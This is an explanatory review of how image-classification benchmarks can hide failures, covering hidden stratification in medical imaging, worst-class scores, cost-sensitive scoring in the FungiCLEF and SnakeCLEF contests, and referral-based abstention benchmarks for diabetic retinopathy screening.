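These findings are compatible with the strong correlations in the previous section. Miller and colleagues mostly tested trained models on new images of the same classes, while Fang and colleagues retrained networks for different tasks. An improvement in telling dog breeds apart may carry over to new photographs of dogs without helping a network classify cassava leaves.

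Some improvements may also be specific to how ImageNet's makers chose and labelled their photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two classes, although each had only one label. In 650 of them, most people thought the main object was not the one in the label. Models still predicted the official label much more often than they would by choosing one of the objects at random. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier in uniform. A model can learn that "pickelhaube" is the expected answer even when the uniform is more prominent, which raises its ImageNet score but is of little use elsewhere.

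### How an average can hide the patients who matter most

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be life-threatening until it is treated, usually with a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier for detecting the condition in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no drain. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one, so the classifier could score well by recognising the drain.

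| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall score mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital would want the classifier mainly for untreated patients, and it performed much worse on them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains distinct groups that the labels do not record, and the classifier does badly on some of them. They found a milder case in a hip fracture detector that caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. It caught only 91.1% of the fractures they labelled "cervical", which are in the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of all the fractures but about seven of the 12 misses. The detector also caught only 90% of subtle fractures, where a doctor might most want help. There were only 38 of these, so the true miss rate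 for them could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

The effect also appears outside medicine. In a longer version of the same paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They trained a network to recognise only the groups, then checked its accuracy on each class. In some groups, accuracy on the worst class was more than 30 percentage points below the group's average. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4 points, but accuracy on dolphins fell by 14, from 78% to 64%.

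More detailed training labels may help. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, found in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* that a system trained to recognise a wide range of findings on chest X-rays held up much better across subgroups of pneumothorax patients. So the chest drain result shows that an average can hide poor performance on a subgroup, but this weakness is not a fixed limit of such classifiers.

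Averages can also hide cases where models with better benchmark scores tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the models' performance on familiar X-rays and their performance on all 71,433 images in the fifth collection was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of these images, it was −0.60.

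Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on 77% of the images. Suppose a new model is 10 percentage points more accurate than the old one on 23% of the images and 2 points less accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 0.8 points higher, even though it is worse for most patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues used a computer search to choose the subset that made the correlation as low as possible, so a negative number is not surprising in itself. But the pattern also held for models they had kept out of the search, and it did not appear in random subsets of the images. Its practical meaning is less clear. The largest reported difference between the subset and the full collection was that 68% of the subset had a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall. That difference would not help a doctor much in deciding which patients the better model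 might harm. The size of such subsets also varies widely. In a benchmark that tests models on sketches, the largest clear example covered only 6% of the images.

### Scoring the worst class

On ImageNet, a model that got every image of one class wrong would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, because there are 1,000 equally large classes. One remedy is to report the worst result as well as the average. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proposes several such scores, which researchers can calculate from existing test sets.

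*No One Left Behind* recommends looking at the lowest recall, where recall is the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly, and at the harmonic mean of the recalls. For n classes with recalls r₁ to rₙ, the harmonic mean is n / (1/r₁ + … + 1/rₙ), which falls sharply when any recall is close to zero. This is how the scores compare for ten equally large classes, nine of which have a recall of 99%:

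| Recall of the tenth class | Accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 52.4% |
| 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

However, the class with the lowest recall is not necessarily the most dangerous one to misclassify. It might be a breed of terrier, where a mistake would do little harm. The lowest measured recall among many classes also tends, by chance, to be below that class's true recall. The usual ImageNet test set has 50 images per class, so even if the true recall were 80% for all 1,000 classes, the lowest measured recall would probably be around 60%.

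Average accuracy sometimes predicts accuracy on the worst group well. In their satellite test, Miller and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on shifted data in the world region where it did worst, and scores on familiar data predicted this very well.

Someone first has to discover that a hidden group exists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three approaches. Experts can list and label the important groups in advance, but they may overlook some. They can also review the classifier's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains, but a rare group may not stand out. The third approach is to have a program sort the images of a class into clusters and look for one with many errors. For pneumothorax, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images showed a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The same method did not separate the known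 groups well on X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping patients by attributes in their hospital records cannot reveal failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image signal.

Newer methods try to find the neglected cases automatically. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, yet misclassify a duck in a forest. Kumar slightly altered the training images and recorded which ones the trained network then classified differently. These tended to be the birds in unusual places, and giving them more weight in retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%.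 With correct group labels, accuracy on that group was 85.8%.

Such gains are hard to confirm when the group is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting a network's reliance on misleading cues, mostly on datasets with only two examples of each minority group. The researchers chose settings by average accuracy across the groups in the validation data, images set aside for that purpose. Because a model can get two images right by luck, these scores were much higher than the final test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

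## How do benchmarks charge more for dangerous mistakes?

A benchmark's scoring rule can include a cost matrix, so that a dangerous mistake lowers a classifier's score more than a trivial one. Two competitions in LifeCLEF, a yearly series of contests in recognising living things, have done this with photographs of wild species. FungiCLEF gives an extra penalty for calling a poisonous mushroom edible, and SnakeCLEF for calling a venomous snake harmless.

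### Three scores for the same mushrooms

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, by Picek, Šulc and Matas, describes the 2024 contest, in which entrants trained classifiers on 295,938 photographs of 1,604 species. The photographs came from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where members of the public record their finds and experts check the species. Each observation includes one or more photographs of a specimen and notes such as the date and habitat.

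The test set had 22,412 observations, nearly all from the same atlas. Almost half of its species did not appear in the training set, and the correct answer for these was "unknown".

The organisers calculated three scores, all of which are better when lower. The species error is the share of observations with the wrong answer. The poison cost adds 100 for each poisonous specimen called edible and 1 for each edible specimen called poisonous, then divides by the number of observations. The combined score, which decided the official ranking, is the sum of the two. This is what each kind of mistake adds before the division:

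| Mistake | Species error | Poison cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edible species called another | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One poisonous species called another | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edible species called poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisonous species called edible | 1 | 100 | 101 |

Each score had a different winner. The table gives the final results for six of the seven teams and for a simple model the organisers supplied. The seventh team had the same scores as that model.

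| Team | Species error | Poison cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack-etheredge | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.667 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.275 | 0.438 | 0.693 |
| IES | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.362 |
| upupup | 0.377 | 0.072 | 0.513 |
| DS@GT | 0.391 | 1.604 | 2.044 |
| Organisers' model | 0.500 | 0.651 | 1.153 |

Team upupup ranked fifth on species error but first on poison cost, while chirmy ranked second and fourth. Dividing the poison cost by 100 gives the maximum share of observations in which a poisonous specimen was called edible, about 7 in 10,000 for upupup and 40 in 10,000 for chirmy. The true numbers are probably lower, because false alarms also add to the poison cost.

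DS@GT had a lower species error than the organisers' model but more than twice its poison cost. A program that called every mushroom poisonous would have had a lower poison cost than DS@GT, just below 1. However, the team had technical trouble submitting its model and got much better results after the contest, so its official scores are not a fair test of its method.

A row of the table may combine results from different models, because a team could enter a different model for each score. Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, who competed as IES, list one entry per team in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*. The jack-etheredge entry there has a species error of 0.244 and a poison cost of 0.163, about twice the team's best. The main contrast remains, since upupup's entry has a higher species error than chirmy's (0.390 versus 0.269) but a much lower poison cost (0.072 versus 0.415).

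The differences in poison cost among the top three teams are too small to mean much. According to Picek and colleagues, the final ranking used 20% of the test set, or about 4,500 observations. Calling one more poisonous specimen edible would have raised a team's poison cost by about 0.022, while only 0.010 separated first place from third. The gap between third and fourth place equals about 14 such mistakes, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

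### How the teams reduced the poison cost

With penalties of 100 and 1, the threshold formula given earlier implies that a classifier should call a mushroom poisonous whenever the probability of poison is above about 1%. Team upupup did exactly that. Tan, Li and colleagues explain in *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* that they merged the 49 poisonous species into one class, so that their network gave a single probability for all of them. If it exceeded the threshold, a second network chose the poisonous species. They tried five thresholds on validation images:

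| Threshold | Poison cost |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.258 |
| 15% | 0.237 |
| 10% | 0.204 |
| 5% | 0.184 |
| 1% | 0.123 |

Compared with no threshold, the 1% threshold reduced the poison cost from 0.287 to 0.123 but raised the species error from 38.1% to 39.5%.

IES used a similar method called re-ranking. Its system found the most probable poisonous species and moved it to first place if its probability was more than 1/α of the top species' probability. With α set to 10, a mushroom that scored 60% for an edible species and 7% for a poisonous one would get the poisonous label. Wolf and colleagues report these results on validation images:

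| α | Species error | Poison cost |
|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | 0.410 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 |

They do not report the number of false alarms, but the table implies a minimum. At an α of 10, the species error is higher by 0.006, or 60 observations in 10,000. Re-ranking can only change an edible label to a poisonous one, so every correct answer that becomes wrong must be a false alarm, and there were at least about 60 of these. The poison cost still fell by 0.105, so the system must also have called at least 11 fewer poisonous specimens edible. It therefore raised at least five false alarms for each dangerous mistake it avoided, which lowered the poison cost because a dangerous mistake counts 100 times as much as a false alarm. At an α of 20, the extra false alarms added more to the poison cost than preventing further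 dangerous mistakes removed.

Wolf and colleagues point out that the poison cost counts "unknown" as edible, so answering "unknown" for a poisonous specimen carries a penalty of 100. When Tan and colleagues added a step that labelled doubtful specimens "unknown", their species error fell from 43.1% to 36.5%, but their poison cost rose from 0.323 to 0.483.

IES avoided this by requiring much more uncertainty to replace a poisonous label with "unknown" than to replace an edible one. It measured uncertainty by entropy and set the thresholds at 7 for poisonous labels and 2.5 for edible ones. Entropy cannot exceed about 7.4 with 1,604 species, so a poisonous label almost never became "unknown".

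That made sense under the contest's rules, but the rules do not fit a forager's needs. A forager told that a mushroom is unknown should leave it alone, which does no harm. And because a species missing from the training set also counts as edible, mistaking a deadly one for a familiar edible mushroom adds nothing to the poison cost.

It is also easy to attach a penalty to the wrong mistake. In *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification*, Etheredge, who competed as jack-etheredge, describes a training penalty for poison errors. The published formula applies the factor of 100 to edible specimens called poisonous, which reverses the contest's rule, although the paper states that rule correctly elsewhere. If the code matched the formula, the network learned to avoid the less dangerous mistake.

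### Snakes from three regions

Venomous snakebites kill or disable more than half a million people a year, according to Picek, Hrúz and Durso in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024*. Doctors may need to know the species to choose an antivenom. Entrants in SnakeCLEF 2024 trained their classifiers on public photographs of 1,784 species, nearly half of all snake species. The 8,865 test images came from private individuals and museums that had never put them online, so no classifier could have been trained on them.

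The penalty for each snake depends on the mistake:

| | Correct species | Another harmless species | Another venomous species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless snake | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Venomous snake | 0 | 5 | 2 |

One of the contest's two scores is the total of these penalties. The other is a percentage that combines the rates of the four kinds of mistake with F1, averaged over species. Team upupup won on both, with these results in each region (the last column is the total penalty divided by the number of observations):

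| Region | Observations | Percentage score | Total penalty | Penalty per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 1,370 | 91.0% | 325 | 0.24 |
| India | 2,395 | 81.2% | 1,844 | 0.77 |
| Southern Africa | 462 | 75.8% | 358 | 0.77 |

The total penalty for southern Africa was low mainly because there were so few observations. Picek and colleagues describe the region's penalties as relatively low and suggest that it has fewer harmless snakes that mimic venomous ones, but the best classifier's penalty per snake was as high there as in India and more than three times as high as in Central America. The high penalties per snake matter in both places. The organisers consider the southern African images the most realistic, because many came from people who wanted a snake identified, and India has 40,000 to 60,000 snakebite deaths a year, more than any other country.

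The overview defines the total penalty as "Track 1" and the percentage as "Track 2", but reverses these names in its charts and results. The two scores rank all nine teams in the same order, but both give extra weight to dangerous mistakes, so accuracy might have ranked the teams differently.

*Multibranch Co-training to Mine Venomous Feature Representation*, by Wang, Li and colleagues on the winning team, reports an accuracy of 69.8% and a percentage score of 83.6% for the team's final entry. It also gives both figures for two groups of five results from the team's own models. Within each group, accuracy and the percentage score give the same ranking, but the rankings sometimes differ when results are compared across groups. For example, one model had an accuracy of 67.1% and a score of 81.1%, while another had a higher accuracy, 68.1%, but a lower score, 80.0%.

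It makes sense that accuracy is a better guide to SnakeCLEF scores than to FungiCLEF's poison cost. SnakeCLEF penalizes every wrong species by at least 1 and the worst mistake by only 5, so the total depends heavily on the number of mistakes. In the poison cost, most wrong species add nothing, but a few add 100.

The percentage score is harder to interpret than it looks. Wang and colleagues give it as

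The SnakeCLEF 2023 snake identification challenge penalizes mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one five times as heavily as confusing two harmless species. Its score is (F1 + (100 − HH) + 2 × (100 − HV) + 2 × (100 − VV) + 5 × (100 − VH)) / 11, where F1 is the macro-averaged F1 score as a percentage. HH and HV are the percentages of harmless snakes misclassified as another harmless species or as a venomous one. VV and VH are the percentages of venomous snakes misclassified as another venomous species or as a harmless one.

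HV is the percentage of harmless snakes called venomous, and VH is the percentage of venomous snakes called harmless. HH is the percentage of harmless snakes confused with another harmless species, and VV is the percentage of venomous snakes confused with another venomous species. Suppose a program called every snake a Russell's viper, which is venomous. HV would be 100, VV would be close to 100, HH and VH would be 0, and F1 would be almost 0. The score would be about 600/11, or 55%. Four of the nine teams scored less than that. The lowest possible score is about 27%, although the organisers give it as 0%.

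### Who set the penalties?

The organisers of both contests chose the penalties themselves. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* introduces the mushroom penalties without explaining why the penalty for a dangerous mistake should be 100 rather than 10 or 10,000. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* says the organisers chose the snake penalties to illustrate that one mistake is worse than another, and does not claim that the numbers reflect real risks.

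They also made two assumptions that they knew to be false. One was that a single antivenom works for every venomous bite, when there are hundreds of antivenoms and each works only for bites from certain species. The other was that antivenom does a healthy person no serious harm, when it can cause a severe and occasionally fatal allergic reaction. The penalties do not quite follow even from these assumptions. If one antivenom treated every bite, confusing two venomous species would do no medical harm, yet it carries twice the penalty of confusing two harmless ones.

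We can judge a set of penalties by the decisions it would lead to. Suppose a snake must be one of two species, one venomous and one harmless. Under SnakeCLEF's penalties, the classifier should name the venomous species only if its probability is above 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. At a probability of 25%, it should name the harmless one. Few people who had just been bitten would accept that, so the penalty of 5 for calling a venomous snake harmless is almost certainly too low as a measure of medical harm.

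The mushroom penalties are more cautious, but probably still too low for the deadliest species. Under a 100-to-1 penalty, a forager should risk eating a mushroom with a 0.9% chance of being poisonous. That might be tolerable if the poison caused a stomach ache, but not if it destroyed the liver, as death cap poison does. The score uses the same penalty for both. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) even lists inedible species as poisonous, because they can also cause serious illness.

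The organisers of the 2023 mushroom contest published how often each team mistook poisonous mushrooms for edible ones and edible ones for poisonous, so readers can test other penalties on the results.

| Team | Species error | Poisonous called edible | Edible called poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 24.9% | 5.31% | 2.05% |
| word2vector | 38.0% | 9.73% | 2.48% |
| stefanwolf | 41.7% | 6.73% | 2.56% |
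| SSSAMMMM | 46.7% | 15.49% | 2.36% |

Together with the published poison costs, these rates imply that about 2.5% of the observations were poisonous. For a penalty of c instead of 100, the combined score is therefore

species error + 0.025 × c × (share of poisonous called edible) + 0.975 × (share of edible called poisonous).

Meng18 has the lowest rate in every column, so it ranks first whatever the penalty, c. Second place goes to stefanwolf when c is 100, because its combined score of 0.611 is lower than word2vector's 0.648, but word2vector would be second if c were below about 50. A benchmark's organisers could publish this calculation with every ranking, so that readers who disagree with the penalties can see whether different ones would change the order.

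A biologist looking for new species would want different penalties. The 2023 contest had another score for this use, with a penalty of 10 for overlooking an unknown species and only 0.1 for labelling a known species "unknown". On this score, word2vector beat stefanwolf, although it had done worse on poison cost.

Even a carefully chosen penalty would measure harm only roughly. The Atlas of Danish Fungi, for instance, gives users a list of likely species to compare with reference photographs, and some users will notice a mistake before it causes harm. The total penalty also depends on the mix of test images. Most bites in Central America come from one species, the terciopelo, so a classifier that often mistakes it for a harmless snake could do more damage there than its total penalty suggests.

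Rough penalties can still be useful, because developers respond to them. In 2023, Picek and colleagues noted that none of the mushroom teams had tuned its decisions to each of the scores. A year later, two of the three teams with the lowest poison-related penalties had changed their decision rules to reduce them. Picek and colleagues also report that adapting the training to the penalties always helped in SnakeCLEF 2024.

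Sometimes this improves accuracy as well. Wang and colleagues trained their snake classifier with extra branches, one for venomous species and one for harmless ones. With one type of network, the percentage score rose from 81.1% to 84.5% and accuracy from 67.1% to 70.6%, although they also changed how they processed the test images. Better recognition can reduce both kinds of mistake, while moving a threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

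### Why similarity is not danger

Some researchers grade mistakes using a class hierarchy, a tree in which similar classes share a branch. The grade depends on the distance in the tree between the true class and the assigned one, so mistaking a terrier for a truck is a much larger error than mistaking it for another breed of terrier. Once they have a tree, researchers don't have to set a separate penalty for each of ImageNet's 999,000 possible confusions.

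Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Making Better Mistakes* that image classifiers now make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones are as likely as ever to be absurd or catastrophic. They propose two changes to the usual training loss that use the class hierarchy, and report that these do better than earlier methods on several measures in tests on a version of ImageNet and a large collection of wildlife photographs.

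Distance in a hierarchy is a reasonable measure of how absurd a mistake is, but a poor measure of its danger. The blusher, a mushroom people eat cooked, and the poisonous panther cap both belong to the genus *Amanita*. In a tree based on biological classification, confusing them is one of the smallest possible errors, yet it could put someone in hospital. Confusing the blusher with an edible bolete is a much larger error, but the forager still gets an edible meal. Similarly, the boomslang, a dangerous African snake, is in the same family as the harmless green snake that Picek and colleagues show beside it as a lookalike.

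A hierarchy can still help a classifier avoid dangerous mistakes. Wolf and colleagues trained their mushroom network to recognise the genus as well as the species. This reduced the poison cost from 0.220 to 0.181, while the species error barely changed. They think it helped because most genera in the data contain only edible species, so a network that gets the genus right will usually avoid confusing edible and poisonous mushrooms. But genera such as *Amanita* contain both, so the scoring rule still needs a separate penalty for poison.

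### After 2024

FungiCLEF changed its focus in 2025 to species with only one to four training observations each. Janouskova, Matas and Picek ranked the 74 teams by top-5 accuracy, the share of observations for which the correct species was among the classifier's five best guesses. The winner reached 78.9% (*Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*).

This score is sensible for an expert who wants a shortlist of rare species, but it doesn't account for whether a species is poisonous. A list of four edible species followed by the correct, deadly one counts as a full success. The choice of score again affected the ranking, since the teams in second and third place would have ranked differently if the organisers had counted only the first guess.

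LifeCLEF's 2026 programme has five contests, on individual animals, marine life, plants, plant pests, and birdsong and other natural sounds. It does not include FungiCLEF or SnakeCLEF.

Researchers can still test for dangerous mushroom mistakes with FungiTastic, which Picek and colleagues built from about 350,000 observations in the Danish atlas. Classifiers train on finds made up to the end of 2021 and are tested on finds from 2023, just as they would have to identify new finds in real use. A smaller test set has 2,041 observations with species confirmed by DNA sequencing, which should reduce labelling errors. FungiTastic keeps the penalties of 100 and 1 for poison mistakes, but users can also set their own under its guide to *Cost-sensitive Classification*. A hospital's poison centre could therefore penalise mistakes about death caps much more heavily than mistakes about a mushroom that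 causes a stomach ache.

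## How do benchmarks test whether a model knows when to ask a human?

An eye clinic can refer doubtful images to a doctor instead of acting on every label a classifier gives, as the bank of the 1990s passed doubtful checks to a clerk. A benchmark for abstention has to measure both how many mistakes remain among the images the classifier labels and how many images it refers to people, because a classifier that refers every image makes no mistakes but saves no work.

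### Chow's rule

One way to combine the two measurements is to give each a price. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and asking a human costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Asking is cheaper when c < 1 − p, which means the classifier should abstain when

p < 1 − c.

Chow's rule, which Chow (1970) set out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, determines when a classifier should answer and when it should ask a human. If the cost of asking is a fifth of the cost of a mistake, the classifier should answer only when its top class has a probability of at least 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. In this example, the classifier should answer whether the probability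 is 88% or 96%, so it only needs to determine that the probability is above 80%. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so the classifier should never ask if the cost of asking is more than half the cost of a mistake.

When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, each label needs its own threshold, as *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes. Let p now be the probability of disease, and let a miss cost M, a false alarm F and a referral r. Calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of p × M, and calling the patient ill has one of (1 − p) × F. Referral is the cheapest option when it costs less than both:

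r / M < p < 1 − r / F.

With M at 20, F at 1 and r at 0.2, the clinic should refer everyone whose probability of disease is between 1% and 80%. If M, the penalty for a miss, were only 1, the range would be 20% to 80%, and a patient with a 5% risk would go home without seeing a doctor.

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

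### Drawing a referral curve

Benchmark designers rarely know what it costs to refer an image to a human, so they usually report results for many referral rates. They sort the test images by how uncertain the classifier is, remove the most uncertain 10%, and calculate its accuracy on the rest. They repeat this at 20%, 30% and so on, then plot accuracy against the share of images referred.

If a classifier mislabels 15 of 100 images and is most uncertain about those 15, the curve rises from 85% to 100% as it refers them to a human. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, referral is no better than choosing images at random, and the curve stays at about 85%.

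A clinic that needs 95% accuracy can use the curve to find the smallest share of images that doctors would have to check. If its doctors have time for only 20% of the images, it can use the curve to find the accuracy it would get on the rest.

### Retina photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening for it is a natural test for abstention because programmes photograph the retina and refer patients who show signs of the disease. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues built a benchmark from a public competition with 35,126 training photographs and 53,576 test photographs. A specialist had graded each one from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The classifier had to predict whether the grade was 2 or higher, which counts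 as sight-threatening.

Only 19.2% of the test photographs are positive, so a program that never reports disease is 80.8% accurate. The British National Health Service recommends that such systems reach at least 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes detected) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared), and the benchmark marks this minimum as a more useful reference point. A classifier exactly at that minimum would be 81.0% accurate on these photographs, 0.2 percentage points higher than the program that never reports disease. Per 10,000 eyes, the classifier would miss 288 diseased ones and raise 1,616 false alarms, while the program would miss all 1,920 diseased eyes.

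Filos and colleagues compared several ways of measuring uncertainty:

- An ordinary network gives one probability of disease, and the closer this is to 50%, the more uncertain it is.
- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout switches off a random part of the network, repeats this 100 times for each image, and averages the answers.
- A deep ensemble averages several networks trained from different random starting points.
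- Mean-field variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights and draws new values for each run.

For methods that average several answers, the benchmark measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average probability p, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Entropy is highest when p is 50%. If half the runs give 99% and half give 1%, the average is 50% and the image goes to a doctor, even though every run was confident.

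These are the results on the original test set, in per cent. "Random" means an ordinary network with images referred by lot.

| Method | AUC, none referred | AUC, 30% referred | AUC, 50% referred | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 30% referred | Accuracy, 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 82.5 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| MC dropout | 82.1 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
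| Deep ensemble | 81.8 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 82.1 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.1 |
| Ordinary network | 82.0 | 82.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Random | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

When no eyes are referred to a human, the methods are nearly tied, and none is more than five percentage points more accurate than a model that never reports disease. This is partly because the researchers gave diseased eyes extra weight in training to make up for their rarity. By the odds correction described earlier, a network trained this way should output 50% for an eye whose true probability of disease is about 20%. The weighting in effect treats a miss as about four times as bad as a false alarm, which is sensible for screening but lowers accuracy.

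With half the images referred, the methods are six points apart in accuracy. The clearest comparison is between MC dropout and the ordinary network, because Filos and colleagues used the same trained networks for both and changed only how they calculated the answer and its uncertainty. Referring half the images raised accuracy by 6.8 points with MC dropout and by 1.9 points without it.

Accuracy after referral can be misleading, because the remaining images may include a smaller share of diseased eyes than the full set. If so, even a program that never reported disease would score higher on them. AUC does not depend on that share, and the methods rank in the same order by AUC at 50% referral, though the gaps between them are smaller.

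Filos and colleagues also argue that small standard datasets had misled the field. Researchers had mostly compared such methods on tables of numbers from the UCI archive, with 4 to 16 inputs per case. In one such comparison, by Bui and colleagues, mean-field variational inference had an average rank of 7.5, while MC dropout came second to last at 12.1. On the retina photographs, the simpler MC dropout did better than mean-field variational inference.

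The reversal is less clear than it sounds. Filos and colleagues also report later results on nine UCI datasets, where MC dropout has the better log-likelihood, a score for probabilistic predictions, on seven. The early ranking may therefore have reflected poor tuning as much as the small datasets. The retina comparison was also slightly unfair to the variational method. That method stores two numbers for each weight, so the researchers gave it a narrower network to keep the total size equal.

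### Severe disease and Indian patients

A clinic most needs a classifier to abstain in situations its training did not cover. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, added two such situations to the benchmark and named the extended version RETINA. They used a network about ten times as large and compared 12 methods, running each from at least six random starting points.

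The severity shift removes all severe cases (grades 3 and 4) from training, leaving 33,545 photographs, and tests the networks on 3,524 severe ones. Every image in this test shows disease, so accuracy is the share of severe cases the classifier recognises.

| Method | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 87.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| MC dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
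| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Radial variational inference, a variant of the mean-field method | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

When no cases were referred to a doctor, the ordinary network missed about 900 of the 3,524 severe cases and MC dropout missed about 480. When half the cases were referred, MC dropout missed about nine of the remaining 1,762 and the radial method missed about 700. The radial method's remaining misses are the most dangerous kind, because the classifier was confident and no doctor would have looked at the image.

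These referral rates apply only to the severe cases. A clinic cannot set a referral rate for severe cases because it doesn't yet know which cases are severe. It has to choose one uncertainty threshold for all patients, and with that threshold it might refer far fewer than half of the severe cases.

Band and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could separate the severe photographs from the familiar ones. The ensemble of radial networks did this best, with an AUC of 79.7%, although it recognised only 58.0% of severe cases after referring half of them. MC dropout had an AUC of 34.9%, so it was usually less uncertain about severe cases than about ordinary ones. This was reasonable because severe disease often looks like an exaggerated form of moderate disease, and MC dropout usually labelled it correctly. A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly, so detecting unfamiliar images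 can be a poor way to choose which ones to refer to a doctor.

In the country shift, the networks were trained on all 35,126 American photographs and tested on 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and had more blur and other flaws. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred |
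|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

The ensemble of MC dropout networks was the best method on American eyes but almost useless for choosing which Indian patients to refer. It made 84 mistakes per 1,000 American photographs, and referring 500 of the photographs left 11 mistakes. It made 124 mistakes per 1,000 Indian photographs, and referring 500 left 60, only two fewer than referring 500 at random would have left. The ensemble of mean-field networks was less accurate on American eyes, but referring 500 of the Indian photographs cut its mistakes from 130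 to about 32.

A buyer who looked only at the usual score, AUC without referral, would have had no warning that the MC dropout ensemble would do worse in India as it referred more patients. Without referral, its AUC was higher on the Indian photographs (94.1%) than on the American ones (92.5%). Nearly all the methods passed the NHS minimum in India, whereas only the MC dropout versions passed it in the US. But as the ensemble referred more Indian patients, its AUC on the rest fell to 86.8% at 50% referral and 62.3% at 70%, probably because it referred the diseased eyes it was unsure about and kept the diseased eyes it had confidently called healthy.

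Band and colleagues conclude that on Indian photographs most methods are no better than random referral. That holds for AUC, but several methods gained five to eight points of accuracy when they referred half the patients. AUC on the remaining images is a harsh measure because a few confident misses can lower it sharply once most other diseased eyes have been referred, though those few patients matter a great deal to a clinic.

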